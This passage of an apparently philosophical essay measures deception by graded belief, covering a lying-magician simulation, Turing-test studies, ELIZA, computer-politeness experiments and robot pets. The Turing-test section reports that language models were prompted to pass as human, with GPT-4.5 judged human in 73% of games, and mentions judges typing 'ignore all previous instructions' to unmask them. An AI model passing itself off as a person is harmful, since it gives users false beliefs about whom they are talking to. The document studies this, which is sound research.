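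Trust determines how she reads a prediction. At 0.5 she ignores it. Near 1 she treats "tails" almost as if she had seen the coin land tails, and near 0 she treats it almost as if she had seen heads. At levels in between, the prediction has a weaker effect, toward tails if her trust is above 0.5 and toward heads if it is below.

The researchers compared three styles of lying:

- In simple lying, the magician names the side that is less likely to come up. With the 70% coin he always says tails, and he is right 30% of the time.
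- In gambler's lying, he tosses the coin in secret, predicts the opposite of what he saw, and tosses again in front of the player. With the same coin he is right 42% of the time.
- In clairvoyant lying, he knows how the coin will land and predicts the opposite, so he is always wrong.

They also varied how often the magician lied, from never to always in steps of 10%, and ran every combination of coin, style and frequency 1,000 times. For comparison, they included a player who ignored the predictions and only watched the tosses. Their main score was the total squared error across the eleven coins, which runs from 0 to 2. Because this score doesn't depend on how close a wrong coin's bias is to the true one, they also recorded how far the player's expectation of heads was from the coin's true bias.

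### Which lies did the most damage

When the magician lied constantly, he did the most damage with what Trpin and colleagues call medium lies, about coins that landed on one side 70% or 80% of the time. When he lied outright, always saying tails about a coin that always landed heads, the player soon learned to take his predictions as meaning the opposite. If the coin was fair, she learned that he was useless and ignored him. Trpin and colleagues conclude that in the longer term partial lies generally do more damage than outright ones.

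If that is right, a scale of insincerity cannot also serve as a scale of deception. By Marsili's standard, the magician is most insincere when he is certain that his prediction is false, but over 500 rounds those predictions harm the player less than predictions he thinks are only unlikely to be true.

The style of lying mattered too. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the player never assigned the true coin the stated probability within 500 rounds.

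| Probability never reached | Predictions ignored | Simple lying | Gambler's lying | Clairvoyant lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 34.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 43.8% | 6.6% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 47.9% | 58.7% | 54.5% | 50.4% |

These figures pool all the coins and all the frequencies of lying, including magicians who mostly told the truth, so they compare styles of lying rather than degrees of it. They also appear to describe averaged runs, since each percentage matches a whole number out of 121, the number of coin and frequency combinations. Even so, they show that simple lying caused almost all the serious harm. A player who listened to a clairvoyant liar did about as well as one who ignored him.

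In more than 70% of cases, players who took account of the predictions also became confident of the true coin sooner than those who ignored them. With simple lying, they reached a probability of 0.99 in about 150 rounds on average, compared with about 263 for players who ignored the magician. But these averages exclude cases in which the player never reached 0.99. Simple lying produced more of those cases, so the averages may make players seem to learn faster under it than they did.

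### Why the player goes wrong

Trpin and colleagues first say that partial lies are dangerous because trust survives them longer. A forecaster who announces rain whenever the chance is 30% will be right three times in ten, and can excuse the misses by saying that forecasts are never perfect. Under the simulation's rule, Larry's trust after ten such forecasts would be 0.33, compared with 0.08 if all ten had been wrong.

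That is true, but the harm in the simulation has a different cause. At 0.33, the player already distrusts the magician and takes "tails" as evidence for heads. Trpin and colleagues attribute the harm to this medium level of distrust, which leads her to correct for his lies and end up worse off than if she had ignored him.

Suppose, for example, that the true coin lands heads 70% of the time, the magician always says "tails", and the player's trust has settled at 0.3. She then puts the chance that he would say "tails" at 0.58 if this is the 70% coin and 0.62 if it is the 80% coin. Each time he says it, the odds shift towards the 80% coin by a factor of about 1.07. The tosses shift the odds back towards the 70% coin, but only by a factor of about 1.03 a round. If she starts out thinking the two coins equally likely, then after a hundred rounds of a typical run she thinks the wrong coin nearly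 fifty times as probable as the true one.

Her mistake is to treat every "tails" as new evidence. A magician who uses the simple style always says the same thing about a given coin, so his hundredth "tails" adds nothing to his first. A player who considered that the magician might be repeating himself would stop listening. So the simulation shows what happens to someone who reasons by this rule, which is not the best one for dealing with such a liar.

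The same calculation applies to an honest magician. If he truthfully names the likelier side of the 70% coin every time, the player's trust settles at 0.7, and "heads" now has the same two chances, 0.58 and 0.62. She becomes just as convinced that it is the 80% coin. Trpin and colleagues found this symmetry and conclude that people should assert outright only what they are highly confident of. This symmetry supports Krauss's worry about the forecaster at 0.51, but it also repeats Benton's point on a larger scale, since the damage to the player can be nearly the same whether the magician is lying or doing his best to tell the truth.

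### What depends on the model

Strong lies, about the coin that landed heads 90% of the time, did only slight damage, perhaps partly because of the choice of coins. The only coin more biased than that one always lands heads, and a single tails rules it out, leaving no more biased coin for the player to choose by mistake. If the set had included a 95% coin, the calculation above would have made her confident that it was the true one, although her expectation of heads would have been off by only 0.05.

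The result also requires the magician to lie often. When he lied less than 80% of the time, the severity of his lies made little difference. If he lies 60% of the time about a coin that always lands heads, he is right 40% of the time, so the player's trust settles at 0.4 and she largely ignores him.

Real people usually start by trusting others, whereas the player starts out neutral. Trpin and colleagues therefore tried players who trusted the magician for a while before they began to check on him. Of the three they describe, the most suspicious trusted him for 10 rounds and the most credulous for 50. Medium lies were still the worst. The more credulous player usually suffered less damage overall, because her early trust held her back from overcorrecting, and she favoured the true coin for a time before moving to the wrong one. This is further evidence against the idea that lasting trust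 is what makes partial lies harmful here.

The most important assumption is that the player sees each toss straight after the prediction. Larry can check a forecast by looking out of the window, but people often cannot check what they hear for years, if ever. Trpin and colleagues think such a delay would usually just make the player ignore the magician for longer. They admit it would be worse if he first earned her trust with true predictions and then told lies she could not check, since her trust would stay high while he misled her. They ran no experiments with people, and offer the danger of partial lies as a hypothesis for others to test.

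*How to Lie If You Must* (2025) presents a computational model of a liar who earns trust first, which its researchers tested on data from an online experiment. In the model, a lie succeeds only if the receiver is willing to accept it as true. Attempts to deceive soon destroy that willingness, but a sender can build it up by telling the truth consistently and exploit it later. The honest messages do no damage when they are sent, and may even make the receiver's beliefs more accurate, although their purpose is to make a later lie work.

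## The Turing test and its yes-or-no verdicts

In the Turing test, the best-known test of whether a machine can fool people, the judge has to pick one of two answers, whereas the player in the coin game could spread her confidence over eleven coins.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the test as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" He started from a party game. A judge sits apart from a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which by putting written questions to both. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as before if a machine took the man's part.

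This standard compares two error rates. Suppose judges mistake the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100. A machine that also fools them in 40 has done as well as the man, even though the judges usually catch it.

Turing also gave his forecast as a rate. He expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. According to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the test in 2014 by convincing 33% of its judges. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that this announcement treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark. Researchers now more often use 50%, the rate at which judges would be unable to distinguish the machine from a human, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

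### Jones and Bergen's test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested recent language models with Turing's three-party game. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a replication with longer conversations.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The median round had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

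The researchers gave every language model a prompt explaining that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. For some games they added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent.

The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. The combined figures and their 95% intervals are calculated from the published counts, so two of them differ by a point from the rounded figures in the paper.

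| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Combined | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 67–78% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 50–62% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 35% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 22% | 15–30% |

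When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual humans. They were not guessing throughout, since they usually recognized ELIZA as a machine. But some judges thought ELIZA was human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

The judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or the conversation's flow (23%), and many reported only a gut feeling. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, which explains how a machine can do better than a person.

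### Longer conversations

Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) also criticizes tests of this kind for limiting message length and making the two sides take turns, which can conceal a machine's weaknesses. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters and allowed only one at a time.

Their replication addressed the first complaint. They had 205 Prolific workers play 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games (interval 51–67%), LLaMa in 56% (48–63%) and ELIZA in 17% (11–26%).

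When Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit, only one judge in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They suggest that short time limits may explain the passes in other studies. But they also used an older model, which could account for the difference.

A Finnish test makes time pressure a less likely explanation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, partly because there is less Finnish text to train on. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. The researchers had told the model to match the length of the human's answers, which they acknowledge may have helped it.

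None of these studies tried to recruit expert judges. Turing said in 1952 that judges should not be experts on machines, and Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists and philosophers for that reason. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them, but left open whether real experts would be.

### Ten guessers and ten certain judges

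Jones and Bergen call the test a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people, meaning to make them falsely believe that it is a real person. Each judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, so the 73% is the share of judges who were deceived, not the degree to which each judge was deceived.

A share of wrong verdicts also reveals little about what the judges believed. Imagine two groups of ten judges, in each of which five pick the machine:

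- In the first group, nobody can tell the witnesses apart. Each judge has a credence of 0.5 that the machine is the human, and picks at random. Each has a squared error of 0.25, which makes 2.5 for the group.
- In the second group, everyone is certain. Five judges are right and have an error of 0. The other five are wrong and have an error of 1 each, which makes 5 for the group.

Both groups produce a rate of 50%, but the second has twice the error. The difference is greater when we look at how the conversation changed the judges' beliefs. Judges know from the start that one witness is a machine, so their credence before the conversation should be 0.5 and their error 0.25. The conversation therefore didn't make the first group's beliefs any less accurate, but in the second group it made five people completely right and five completely wrong.

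Judges in the first group are like the Romans who heard all ten captives claim to be Spartacus. Both witnesses claim to be human, so their claims don't help the judge tell which one is. At most, the machine has stopped her from gaining a true belief, which is negative deception. So a machine could pass the test by being judged human 50% of the time without giving anyone a false belief.

Guessing alone cannot explain GPT-4.5's result. Even if 54% of the judges were guessing, and half of those picked the machine by luck, that accounts for only 27 of the 73 percentage points. The other 46% of judges must all have leaned towards the machine. If any judges leaned correctly towards the human, the share who leaned towards the machine was higher than 46%.

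Jones and Bergen also asked judges to rate their confidence, from 0% for a total guess to 100%. If 0% corresponds to a credence of 0.5 and 100% to a credence of 1, a judge who picks the machine as the human with 80% confidence has a credence of 0.9 in the wrong answer and a squared error of 0.81. A judge who does so with 10% confidence has a credence of 0.55 and a squared error of 0.30. Each counts as one wrong verdict in the 73% rate, so the rate does not show how strongly the judges leaned.

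### What a forced choice does to doubt

The Turing test works like a threshold view with the cut-off at a credence of 0.5, and judges who are exactly at 0.5 must still choose a side. A judge with a credence of 0.51 in the wrong answer counts as fooled and one at 0.49 does not, though few people would say that either judge *believes* anything about which witness is human.

The Finnish researchers found a way to reduce this problem. Their judges chose a witness after every question and again at the end, and rated their confidence from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("completely certain"). Segersven and Henttonen then reclassified every choice with a rating of 1 as undecided.

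| | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each question (178 choices) | 37% | 39% | 24% |
| Final verdict (36 choices) | 47% | 44% | 8% |

Without that step, the 24% would have been counted in the other two columns. The table also shows that doubt became rarer by the final verdict, so some judges apparently became more confident without getting any better at telling the witnesses apart. Among choices made with some confidence, 49% were correct during the conversation and 52% at the end.

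The judges' reasons help explain why. In 23 of the 178 choices, they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in only 2 of these cases and wrong in 15, with 6 undecided. The machine's slang misled them because they already had a false belief about what machines can do.

Tests with one witness have a further problem, because the judge can call everybody human. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports an extreme case from Université Paris Cité, where the judges were themselves language models. They caught only 3 of 49 machines that had minimal instructions to act human, and none that had a detailed persona. Because they said "human" almost every time, their correct identification of humans in 123 of 140 tests is weak evidence that they could tell humans from machines. A high pass rate in such a test may reflect the judge's habits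 more than the machine's skill. The three-party game avoids this problem, since the judge has to call one witness a machine.

### People who are not expecting a machine

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones points out that the judges know they are talking to one person and one machine. Someone who gets a message from a stranger has no such warning, so the same evidence will affect her differently.

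Suppose a machine makes a slip that is ten times more likely to come from a machine than from a person. A judge who starts with even odds on each witness moves to 10:1 and is now 91% confident that this one is the machine, so the slip gives it away in the test. A user who assumes that one stranger in fifty is a machine moves only from 1:49 to 10:49. She is still 83% confident that she is talking to a person, and will probably carry on chatting.

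She was also wrong before the conversation began, when her credence of 0.98 that the stranger was human gave her a squared error of 0.96. The slip reduced that error to 0.69, but she still believes that she is talking to a person, and the machine has been encouraging that belief. In Chisholm and Feehan's terms, it is helping her to keep a false belief, whereas a judge who starts at 0.5 has no belief to keep. If we measured deception only by how far the machine moved her credence, we would miss this and conclude that it had made her more accurate.

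This suggests that the test underestimates how often machines would fool people who aren't looking for them. But it could also overestimate this, because a judge loses nothing by being wrong, while a user has a reason to be careful when a stranger asks for money. Jones and Bergen say future tests could give judges incentives, to see whether they do better when more is at stake.

### Judges who answer correctly

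A judge who identifies the machine counts as not fooled, however close she came to the wrong answer. Suppose an odd reply from the machine makes her 95% sure which witness it is, and its jokes then lower her confidence to 55%. She still gives the right verdict, but the squared error of her estimate has risen from 0.0025 to about 0.20. Like Dr Head, she has become much less sure of the truth without coming to believe something false.

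A confidence rating at the end would reveal that the judge was unsure, and ratings after every message would show her confidence falling. Other effects would not appear in any measure of confidence. In half of Jones and Bergen's games, judges asked about things like opinions, emotions, humour and experiences. A judge might enjoy the machine's jokes, avoid a question because it seemed rude, or tell it something private, and still be certain that it was a machine. Judges correctly chose the human in 102 of the 133 games with ELIZA, and all 102 count the same, whether the judge found ELIZA tedious or grew fond of it.

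## ELIZA, polite computer users and social responses to known machines

ELIZA was the weak opponent in Jones and Bergen's test, but its first users are still the best-known example of people confiding in a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program at MIT in the mid-1960s. He explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) because he wanted readers to stop being impressed by it. He wrote that the "magic crumbles away" once people understand such a program.

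ELIZA ran on scripts, which were lists of keywords with rules for turning a user's sentence into a reply. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who keeps patients talking by handing their own words back to them. Suppose a user types "You are very helpful". The program produces its reply in four steps:

1. It scans the sentence, finds the keyword "you" and replaces it with "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
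2. It tries the first pattern listed under "you", which is "I remind you of" with any words before and after. The sentence doesn't fit.
3. It tries the next pattern, "I are" followed by any words. The sentence fits, and "very helpful" is left over.
4. It adds the leftover words to a stock phrase and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

If a sentence contains several keywords, the program uses the highest-ranked one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the program prints a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. If it finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on", or returns to an earlier remark with "Earlier you said your...".

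Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because therapists can seem to know nothing without losing a patient's confidence. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so read into its replies an understanding that the program lacked.

### What ELIZA's users believed

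A few users thought ELIZA was a person. Weizenbaum wrote that some had been "very hard to convince" otherwise, though he did not say how many. These users had the same false belief as the judges who picked the wrong witness in a Turing test.

Other users knew that ELIZA was a program but felt that it understood them. Weizenbaum thought they protected this impression by making excuses for odd replies, until the excuses became too strained and the impression collapsed. If he was right, their confidence held up for a while and then fell suddenly, instead of declining gradually as the evidence came in, as a Bayesian's would.

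A third reaction was to confide in the program while knowing what it was. The famous example is Weizenbaum's secretary, who first appears in print in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). She had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

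A user who knows that ELIZA is a program can still be deceived about what the program does. Suppose she remains certain that she is typing to a machine, but her credence that it understands her rises from 0.05 to 0.30. Her squared error about whether it is a machine stays at 0, while her squared error about whether it understands her rises from 0.0025 to 0.09. On the graded view, she is slightly deceived about whether it understands her, but on a threshold view with a cut-off at 0.8, she isn't deceived about either question.

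The traditional definition also requires somebody to intend the false belief. Weizenbaum comes close to admitting such an intention when he writes that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. Concealment alone would be negative deception, which many philosophers do not count as deception. But he also wrote that ELIZA showed how easy it is to "create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and creating an illusion is positive deception if the user believes it.

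### The ELIZA effect

People now call such reactions the ELIZA effect, but define the term differently. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, quote two definitions from the 1990s. Douglas Hofstadter defines it as people's tendency to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer strings together. Sherry Turkle defines it as a tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. Hofstadter's definition describes a mistake about the program, whereas Turkle's could also cover people who only act as if it were intelligent.

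Smithsonian magazine's *Why the computer scientist behind the world's first chatbot dedicated his life* (2026) uses the term for projecting human qualities onto a machine, and gives the secretary as its example. But nobody knows whether she projected anything. She may have understood the program accurately and typed something personal anyway. That would be a social response, which means applying the norms used with people to a machine, whatever one believes about it.

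Weizenbaum later interpreted the episode more strongly. In 1967 he took it as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Berry and Ciston quote, he retold it and concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The story doesn't support this conclusion. The secretary asked *Weizenbaum* to leave, and she might have done the same if she had been writing in a diary. Her request suggests she wanted to type something private, but not that she expected the program to understand it.

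The secretary may even have felt free to type what she did because no person would be reading it. *It's only a computer* (2014) proposed that people are less afraid of disclosing personal information when their interviewer is a computer-generated character. If that explains her behaviour, she confided in ELIZA because she was not treating it as a person.

Weizenbaum's instructions also make these early conversations hard to use as evidence. He told first-time users to imagine a personal problem, pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role. Someone reading the transcript could not tell whether the user was confiding in the program or acting.

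### How good the anecdotes are

Weizenbaum is the only source for the story of the secretary, and he told it in different ways. In the 1967 version, she asked to use the program. In a recording aired on the podcast 99% Invisible, he says he asked her to his office and sat her down at the keyboard. Neither version includes what she typed.

Berry and Ciston searched MIT's records for her and considered whether she was fictional or a composite of several users. In August 2024 they added that they were fairly sure of her name, but they did not publish it. They also note that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" whose conversation with ELIZA Weizenbaum printed. Weizenbaum appears to have edited that conversation. The user hopes to get along with her father in an archived version from March 1965, but with her mother in the published version.

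A better anecdote involves a computer scientist named Yershov. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, he told a version of the program that he was tired from travelling, and it printed "Tell me about your family". He then typed out his worries about his wife and children while the writer Pamela McCorduck and others watched. He knew it was a machine, and he is unlikely to have confided in it for privacy, since others were watching.

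The museum's page describes this as a connection between two minds. A simpler explanation is that a tired man read a question about his family and answered it. The anecdote is about one person on one occasion, and he might have talked about his family to anybody that evening. To find out whether the machine made a difference, researchers would have to compare people in different conditions.

### The politeness experiment

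Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford made such a comparison, starting from a rule of ordinary politeness. Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrate the rule with their own book. If one of them phoned to ask how you liked it, you would probably say it was fine, but you might be more critical if someone else phoned. The researchers wanted to know whether people would also be less critical of a computer when it asked about itself.

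The experiment in Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, involved 30 Stanford undergraduates. They all used computers regularly for email and word processing. Each went through the same stages:

- The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and the student rated how much she already knew about each.
- It gave her a multiple-choice test with 12 questions.
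- It told her that she had answered eight correctly, and praised its own teaching with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well".
- She rated the computer on 21 items, such as how friendly or competent it had been, from 1 to 9.

Ten students gave their ratings on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper. The researchers gave the computer no face, voice or name, and it never referred to itself as "I". They deceived the students by telling them that the computer would choose facts to suit them and that the questions had correct answers, but they did nothing to suggest that the computer was a person.

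Students who stayed at the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who moved to the other one. The ratings from those who stayed also varied less. The researchers took this as a further sign of politeness, since they expected honest opinions to differ more than white lies.

A gap of 1.1 points is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. But with only ten students in each group, a gap must be at least about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant by the usual test. Any significant result from such a small experiment will therefore look large, and may exaggerate the true effect.

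A polite student need not have believed anything false. If she privately thought the computer deserved 4.5 but typed 5.6, she was the insincere one, and the computer had no beliefs for her to distort. But her rating may have been honest. The screen that had just displayed praise for the computer's teaching was still in front of her, which could have kept the praise in her mind and improved her opinion of that teaching without changing her belief about whether the computer was a person.

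Asking the same students to rate the tutor again later, on another computer, could separate these explanations. Their scores should drop if they had only been polite, but stay up if they had come to think better of the tutor.

### Politeness without reflection

Nass and Moon explained social responses to computers by what they called mindlessness. People have practised social habits such as politeness so often that a familiar cue can trigger them without reflection. On this account, a student who gives a computer a generous rating is doing what she normally does when somebody asks how they did, without attributing human qualities to the computer or deliberately playing along.

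If this is right, she could sincerely deny that she would ever be polite to a computer even when her behaviour shows that she has been. Asking people how they treat machines would then be a poor way to find out. It would also be a mistake to infer from their politeness that they think the machine has feelings.

Mindlessness covers more than social habits. Nass and Moon also report that people think a television set provides better content when it is labelled a specialist set rather than a generalist one. They are relying on the label, not treating the television as a person. Simone Natale has criticised the idea of mindlessness, and philosophers have suggested other explanations for such responses, including make-believe.

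Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain developed quick responses to social behaviour and has had no time to develop different ones for machines. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) quotes them as saying that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic".

This is hard to reconcile with Nass and Moon's account. A student who automatically believes for a moment that the computer is a social being does have a false belief, even though she also knows better, whereas a student who is only following a habit has none. A rating of 5.6 fits both explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether she was briefly deceived or not deceived at all.

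### The failed replication

Reeves and Nass made the testable claim that all people respond socially to media, whatever their age or experience. Researchers call the general theory CASA ("Computers Are Social Actors") and have used it to design chatbots, robots and virtual assistants.

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original script but left out the paper group, because changing from a screen to paper could affect ratings on its own. The table shows her results beside the original ones. The original difference, expressed in standard deviations, was calculated from the published test statistic.

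| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two computer groups | 20 | 132 |
| Average score, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average score, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Difference in standard deviations | about 1.6 | −0.03 |
| Spread of ratings, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of ratings, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The replication did not find the effect. The 95% interval for the difference was about −0.4 to 0.3 standard deviations, which is consistent with a slight politeness effect but not with one close to the size of the original.

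Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The students of the early 1990s used computers mainly to write, and had never used one that commented on their work and praised itself. She notes that researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, but not to a text-based chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. In another study, people who talked to a chatbot for three weeks found it less likeable and believable with each conversation.

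Novelty does not explain the original result very well, though. People may rate a new gadget highly because it is new, but both groups of students had used the same new tutor, so novelty would have had to make them more polite, not just more impressed. If politeness had simply faded since then, we might also expect both groups in 2022 to give the frank score of 4.5. Instead, both gave about the same score as the polite group in the original study.

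Heyselaar suggests that her participants may have been polite in both rooms because people now tend to assume that computers share everything over a network. If so, the effect has not faded, but the experiment can no longer detect it. But the scores are only roughly comparable, since students in the Netherlands in 2022 may have had different standards for a tutor on American teenagers.

The original difference may also have been mostly luck. The wider theory doesn't depend on those 20 students, because Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) list several other early studies in which adults applied rules of etiquette to computers. Heyselaar describes the later evidence as mixed.

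### How people treat machines and people

Even when people respond socially to machines, they don't treat them just like people. Aharoni and Fridlund compared participants who thought their interviewer was human with participants who thought it was a computer. Those who thought it was human did more to make a good impression, by deferring to the interviewer or trying to engage or appease it. The researchers concluded that the computer did not merit the same social status. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also used a laboratory experiment to challenge the claim that people talk to computers the way they talk to other people.

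This kind of comparison can separate the effect of deception from social responses that occur without it. If an interviewer behaves identically in both conditions, any politeness towards the known computer does not depend on a false belief about what it is. The extra politeness towards the supposed human comes from believing that it is human. A person who is deceived about a machine may therefore do more of the same things that an undeceived person does.

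More recent work with robots has found a similar gap. *One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a task that measures social mindfulness, roughly taking care to leave other people a choice. Participants did not show robots the same consideration they showed humans, even after the researchers changed the setting and materials to suit robots. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which people cooperated more with other humans than with robots.

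### Social responses to language-model chatbots

A chatbot based on a language model gives far more social cues than the Stanford computer, which never used the word "I". In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026), researchers accept Heyselaar's finding about desktop computers but expect people to respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are still new and give richer cues. *One size fits all?* suggests that robots, by contrast, may no longer count as new.

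These judgements show a weakness in the novelty explanation. Without a separate measure of how new a technology is, defenders of the explanation can account for any result by calling the technology new when people respond socially and familiar when they don't.

*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a different proposal, that people who spend a lot of time with machines develop social habits specifically for machines. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year would have stopped applying the rules she uses with people and adopted others. Familiarity would change her social responses and might even strengthen them. Researchers would need to follow the same users for months to test this against the novelty explanation.

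Politeness is also harder to interpret now than it was in the 1990s. The Stanford students had nothing to gain by flattering their computer, but a user who types "please" to a chatbot may be hoping for a better answer. One study discussed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found that exaggerated politeness brings no reliable benefit and that the best level of politeness depends on the language. The survey concludes that the effect of tone on the quality of answers varies from one generation of models to the next. Still, a user who believes that manners help has a practical reason to be polite, so her politeness is not mindless.

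Other behaviour that looks social can come from an accurate belief about the machine. People tend to adopt each other's sentence structures in conversation, and *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) describes earlier research in which they did this *more* with computers than with human partners. The explanation given was that speakers adapted because they knew their partner was a computer and thought its abilities were limited, much as people simplify their English for a beginner.

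*Who Accommodates Whom?* proposes a test of whether that explanation also holds for fluent chatbots. If users are treating the chatbot as a social partner, they should increasingly match the words it uses to manage the relationship. If they are only adapting to its abilities or to the topic, they should match its structural vocabulary instead.

*High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) ruled out mistaken identity by telling participants that they were dealing with an AI. It randomly assigned them a health adviser with either many human-like features or few, and measured social presence, the sense that something responsive is there with you. A user can have this sense without thinking that the adviser is human, just as Yershov could answer a question about his family while remembering that a machine had printed it.

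People can behave socially towards a machine without believing that it is a person, but how far they do so depends on the machine and the period. A finding about desktop computers in the 1990s may not hold for a chatbot in 2026, and neither may Heyselaar's failure to replicate it. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot deceives its users also need to ask what those users think it is and what they think it understands, because a user who types "thank you" may be right about both.

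## Robot pets and three explanations of their effect

ELIZA's users saw only text, but the owner of a robot pet has something to pick up and stroke. Sony's robot dog AIBO could walk, chase a ball and, in a later version, recognise up to 50 spoken commands. It displayed six "emotions", including fear and sadness, by barking, wagging its tail or changing the colour of its eyes. Judith Donath reports in *A Networked Self* that in 1999 a batch of 3,000 sold out in Japan within 17 seconds.

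AIBO had a plastic body and a mechanical walk, so few people could have mistaken it for a dog. Paro is easier to mistake for an animal. *Social Robots and Society* describes it as a robot that looks like a baby seal. It has fur, and it moves and makes noises when people stroke it. Carers use it with older people, including people with dementia. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, its makers wanted it to remind people of a pet and relieve their stress, not to convince them that it was a seal.

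People can respond to Paro in several ways. Imagine three residents of a care home:

- Ada believes that Paro is a live seal, and worries that nobody has fed it.
- Bernard knows that it is a robot and says so, but he strokes it and talks to it every afternoon.
- Celia has dementia, and takes Paro for a seal in the mornings and a toy in the afternoons.

Ada has a false belief, like the patients who took dolls for babies. Whether she and they are deceived depends on whether deception requires an intention to deceive.

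Celia is deceived for part of the day, which is different from being half deceived. Suppose her credence that Paro is alive is 0.9 every morning and 0.1 every afternoon. Her average credence is 0.5, the same as that of someone who is always unsure, but Celia is never that unsure. Her squared error averages 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a person who stays at 0.5. The threshold view easily accounts for her case, since on that view she is deceived in the morning and not in the afternoon.

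Bernard is harder to explain, because he treats Paro like an animal while denying that it is one. He might have a false belief that he does not admit to, be pretending, or be responding automatically.

### A hidden false belief

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, objects to giving robot pets to lonely older people as companions. He discusses AIBO, not Paro, but his argument applies to any robot without feelings. He accepts that robots may entertain people, as a television does, and that a warm, furry one might even relax people as a real animal does. But he argues that owners can get the more important benefits of a pet only by deluding themselves:

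1. A robot feels nothing, so it cannot return anyone's affection.
2. People can love a pet only if they believe that it loves them back.
3. Someone who loves a robot as he would love a real pet must therefore believe something false about it.
4. Most owners know perfectly well that they have a robot, so the error must lie in "mistaken beliefs at a subconscious level".

If this is right, Bernard is deceived about whether Paro cares for him, though not about what it is. Sony encouraged this kind of belief when it advertised AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". An owner who believed the advertisement would be deceived even under the traditional definition, if Sony knew the claim was false.

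The second step is the weak one. People fall in love with others they know don't love them, and they grow fond of tortoises without expecting much in return. If love doesn't require a belief that it is returned, Bernard's affection is not evidence that he holds that belief. And since Sparrow takes the belief to be unconscious, Bernard's denial is not evidence against it either.

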